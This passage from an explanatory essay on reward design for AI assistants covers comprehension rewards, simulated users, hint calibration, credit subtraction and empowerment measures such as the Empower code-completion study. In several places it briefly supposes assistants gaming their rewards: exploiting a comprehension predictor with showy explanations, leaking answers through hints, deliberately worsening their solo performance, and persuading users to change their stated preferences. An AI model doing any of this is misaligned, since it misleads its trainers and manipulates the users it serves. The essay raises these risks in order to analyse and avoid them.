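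### When the simulated user already knows the answer

These tests need a user who could fail them, but a simulated user may understand the code before the conversation starts. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) measured this problem with reading tests. In 71,789 answers, 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 got about 69% right. Six language models instructed to answer like a typical fifth-grader got between 96% and 99% right. Random guessing got only 38% right, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

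Suppose a person would score 40% on a quiz if given the word-count function without explanation, and 80% after a good walkthrough. These two figures are invented, and the simulated user's 97% is typical of the models in the reading tests.

| What the assistant does | Person's quiz score | Simulated user's quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over the function | 40% | 97% |
| Explains each step | 80% | 97% |

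If every simulated user scores 97%, the comprehension term is the same for every conversation in a GRPO group and cancels out of the advantages. The assistant then learns from success alone, even though the reward formula includes comprehension. A gate set at 70% would also have no effect, because every conversation would pass.

Giving the simulated user a detailed list of things it doesn't know helps only partly. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils that were supposed to keep particular misconceptions while talking with a teacher. They examined 130 conversations in which people had already found at least one departure from the assigned profile. In the subtraction and science lessons, the most common departure was that the pupil knew too much.

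The researchers then recreated the moments at which the simulated user had broken its profile. In the subtraction lesson, the original model broke it again in 61.7% of attempts when it received only the teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% when it also received the earlier conversation. Testing a simulated user with isolated questions can therefore make it look more reliable than it will be in training.

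More capable models generally kept to their profiles better in this study, whereas in the reading tests they were less realistic. The instructions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues gave their models explicit misconceptions to maintain, and a capable model may follow such a list more closely. The description "a typical 10-11 year old" leaves the model to work out what a child wouldn't understand.

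Macina and colleagues use a small model that really does get the maths problems wrong, so it doesn't have to fake mistakes. But every competent tutor they tested produced a similar learning gain, between 0.19 and 0.29, and they don't rely on this measure to rank tutors. Outside maths, a model weak enough to misunderstand a ten-line function might also be too weak to hold a realistic conversation about it.

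Trainers could also limit the simulated user's memory. Balog and Bakken have a model extract a limited number of statements from a text and answer questions using only those, which brings its scores closer to the pupils'. *StudentSim* (2026) trains each simulator on a real learner's records. To train simulators this way for finished programs or documents, trainers would first need records of people answering questions about them.

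### Learning from people's answers

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) turned a limited number of human answers into a training reward. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text. A language model gave them hints about what to look for, but not the answer.

The researchers first collected 21,263 judgments from 2,452 volunteers, who were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. They used these judgments to train a predictor that estimates q, the probability that a person will judge a given text correctly after reading a given hint. The reward for a hint was:

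r = max(1 + log q, −5)

The reward is 0.78 for a hint that gives people an 80% chance of being right and −1.30 for one that leaves them a 10% chance. The model wrote eight hints for each text, and GRPO reinforced the better ones. Shu and colleagues then tested the trained models' hints on 693 people.

| Source of the reward | People's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predictor trained on human judgments | 63.7% |
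| Predictor trained on a language model's judgments | 55.1% |
| A language model's preferences between hints | 51.0% |

Another version was rewarded for reaching the correct verdict itself, which is close to a pure success reward. People also scored at least 8 points lower with its hints than with the best version's, so training the model to reach correct verdicts didn't teach it to help people reach them.

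The second row shows a drawback of using a simulated person. The language model that stood in for the volunteers judged 76.4% of the texts correctly. Shu and colleagues suspect that it could already recognise AI writing. If so, its judgments were a poor guide to which hints help people who can't.

However, a hint's wording can imply the verdict. For example, "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests an AI, while "informal emotive language" suggests a person. The model could therefore raise people's accuracy by hinting at the answer, a mild form of solution handover. Participants also had the hints in front of them when they decided. Testing them on new texts without hints would show whether they had learned to recognise AI writing.

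A trainer could apply the same method to finished work by having people use the assistant, quizzing them afterwards, and training a model to predict their scores. The model could then score conversations with simulated users. Wu and colleagues paid $10 per conversation, so 2,000 conversations with people would cost $20,000 at that rate. The test can be short, since the programmers in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues spent only a few minutes looking for faults in each function.

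The assistant might learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, for instance by writing long explanations that look educational but that people skip. The trainer would therefore need to quiz new people as the assistant changes.

A cheaper use of human quizzes is to compare a few finished assistants trained with different weights or gates. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two assistants takes about 140 people per assistant. No published experiment appears to have used people's comprehension of a finished program or document for either purpose.

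### Credit for improving on the user's own work

Rewarding only what the assistant adds sounds like a natural way to protect the user's role:

gain = score with the assistant − user's score alone

Suppose the user alone would produce a working program 40% of the time. The gain over the user's solo success rate is 0.55 if the assistant takes over and succeeds 95% of the time, and 0.50 if they work together and succeed 90% of the time. Taking over still gets a reward 0.05 higher, the same difference as when the reward was success.

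Subtracting the user's solo score has no effect in GRPO, because that score is the same for all eight conversations about a task. Dividing by the room for improvement, as some learning-gain formulas do, also cancels out. The solo score matters only if the reward has other parts, such as a fixed penalty, or if the trainer compares different users or tasks.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar subtraction when language models work together. Each model's credit is the joint score minus the score without that model, which makes training less noisy than giving every model the same reward. A trainer could likewise estimate a user's contribution as the joint score minus the assistant's solo score. But an assistant rewarded for this difference could raise it by getting worse at working alone, unless the trainer measured the solo score with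 a frozen copy of the assistant.

*ComplLLM* (2026) rewards a model for finding information that improves on an existing recommendation. In the supplier comparison, if the user's ranking already reflects the prices, the assistant would earn nothing for pointing them out again, but it would earn a reward for finding an overlooked cancellation fee if that led to a better choice. This discourages repeating what the user has already considered. It doesn't require the user to understand the fee, because the reward depends on how much the information could improve the decision.

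Gains are more useful for checking whom an assistant helps. An average gain of 10 points could mean that beginners gain 30 while experts lose 10. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) says an algorithm provides "uplift" only if every type of person does better with it than alone.

### Empowerment and predictable code

Empowerment measures how much influence a person's actions have on later events. In its original form, it is:

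empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that a person's actions give about what happens next. A person with four buttons has 2 bits of influence if each button opens a different door, and zero if they all open the same one. The formula takes the maximum over all the ways the person could choose their actions, so it doesn't need to include what the person wants.

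Ellis and colleagues apply this idea to code completion in a method called Empower. Typing predictable text, such as a closing bracket, gives a programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write that text and leave the programmer the choices that matter.

Mutual information is hard to compute for whole programs, so Ellis and colleagues use an upper bound. The next piece of text can't reveal more about the rest of the program than the uncertainty about that piece itself. They estimate this uncertainty from the probability π̂ that a language model gives to the text. The assistant's training examples then stop at the largest length i for which:

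−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | code so far) < η

Suppose a programmer has typed "for word in" and the language model gives these invented probabilities to what follows.

| Next piece of code | Probability | Running total in bits |
|---|---|---|
| `text` | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| `.split` | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| `():` | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| `word = word.lower()` | 0.30 | 1.91 |

With η = 0.32, the example ends after the third piece, because the fourth would take the total over the threshold. The programmer then decides whether capital letters matter. With η = 4, the example includes the fourth piece and continues until the combined probability falls to one in sixteen, so the assistant would learn to decide for the programmer whether capital letters matter.

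Ellis and colleagues apply the threshold once, when they prepare the training data. They take a program, pick a random starting point, cut the continuation at the threshold, and train the assistant to imitate the shortened continuation. This requires no reward and no human feedback. A language model wrote the programs as attempts at 4,138 competition problems, and the failed attempts were included.

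Because the examples are fixed, the assistant can't manipulate the measure during training, but the measure can still pick out the wrong text. A variable name may be hard to predict but unimportant, and a common mistake may matter a great deal even though it is easy to predict. A beginner practising loops may also need to write exactly the lines that Empower completes.

### Testing Empower

In simulations, one language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems while another suggested code. The programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a few words of code. The table compares Empower's pass rates with those of the best of several alternatives, including the untrained model and models trained on completions of fixed or random length.

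| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Gemma: best alternative | Llama as programmer: Empower | Llama: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six comparisons, though once by only 2 points. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but only the largest gains in its tables come close to that. The comparisons also leave out the simulated programmer working alone, so they can't show how much any of the assistants helped.

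Ellis and colleagues also calculated a score that combines success with effort:

discounted pass rate = success × 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

Empower had the highest discounted pass rate each time. But using this formula as a reward would discourage participation, because it penalizes each token the programmer writes five times as much as each token they read.

In the human study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, one of which was to simulate a player walking across a grid with lava squares. They worked for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. The assistants were the Empower assistant and the same model without the Empower training, which was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

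| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), as was the 31% higher acceptance rate (p = 0.0002). Participants also judged Empower's suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but this could easily be chance. Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, so despite its higher acceptance rate, each person accepted about 17 of them, compared with 21 from the other assistant. People seem to have liked an assistant that did less of the writing.

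The researchers used η = 4 in this study, which pilot participants tended to prefer, instead of the 0.32 from the simulations. The assistant may therefore have made some real choices for the programmers. Participants had already spent up to 25 minutes on the same problem, so they probably knew what they wanted to write. An assistant that finishes predictable lines suits people in that position, but someone starting from nothing might have preferred longer suggestions.

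The study didn't measure comprehension. The questionnaire covered relevance, deletions and enjoyment, and the editor recorded typing and the suggestions users accepted. Nobody had to explain or change the program afterwards. Code completion also differs from conversation, where a user can ask for a whole function and the assistant can ask questions.

### Nine bits of useless influence

An assistant that maximised empowerment directly could give users plenty of influence over things they don't care about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this with an example. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. A robot can either help with the goals, or block them and unlock a board with seven switches.

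At each of the three steps, the person has eight options: flip one of the switches or leave them alone. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment, although the person can't reach any of the goals. If the robot helps instead, the person can reach all four goals, but there are only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the useless switches. An assistant could similarly offer a user dozens of fonts and colours for a supplier table while ignoring the request to add delivery dates.

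Rewarding the assistant when outcomes reveal what the user wanted doesn't work either. In another example, an interface gives people what they want 90% of the time. If someone rewires it so that each of two goals leads to the other's outcome, an observer can infer the goal just as well, but people never get what they want.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues get their positive guarantees from a measure that includes the goals themselves. Slightly simplified, it is:

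power = log₂ [sum over goals of C(g)]

C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they wanted it. In the word-count example, an assistant that asks both questions can give users any of the four functions, so the sum is 4 and the power is 2 bits. An assistant that always writes the same version satisfies only one kind of user, so the power is 0 bits.

This measure rewards the assistant for leaving the choice to the user. Rewarding success alone does this only when the hidden goals vary enough. But a user who orders the right function with no idea how it works would still get the same 2 bits. To include understanding, the trainer would have to calculate C(g) for the user working without the assistant, which again requires a test. The assistant also needs a model of how people behave when pursuing each goal, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026)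 assumes in its related theory. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of their measures is a safe objective on its own.

### Letting the user decide whether understanding counts

Any of these designs can waste the time of someone who only wants the work done. A trainer could therefore count comprehension only for users who want it:

R = success + 0.5 × v × comprehension

Here v is 1 if the user wants to understand the work and 0 otherwise. Like the simulated user's goal, v is hidden from the assistant, which has to find it out. Suppose half of the users want to understand the work. As in the earlier invented example, working alone gives a success rate of 0.95 and comprehension of 0.3, while working together gives 0.90 and 0.7.

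| What the assistant does | Reward if v = 1 | Reward if v = 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works alone | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.025 |
| Always works with the user | 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.075 |
| Asks, then does what the user prefers | 1.25 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

The assistant's best policy is now to ask whether the user wants to take part, which a reward for success alone would discourage. If v were 1 for every user, the best policy would be to make them all take part, including the office manager with 40 invoices.

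The trainer has to set v before the conversation, because the assistant could otherwise try to change it. Under this formula, the assistant would get a higher reward by persuading users that they want a lesson. If the reward instead used a gate that applied only when v is 1, the assistant would benefit from persuading them that they don't need to understand anything.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) also lets users set such terms. Its algorithm enforces the constraints they choose, including a limit on how far the AI may undermine what they already do well.

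Real users may not know in advance what they will need to understand. Someone who asks for a quick script may still be using it a year later. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an attempt to improve the user's choice without restricting the assistant. Participants received feedback on the implications of their AI use, which reduced how much they handed over to the assistant, and were then tested without it. A trainer could give people such feedback when collecting their preferences, so that v reflects a more informed choice.
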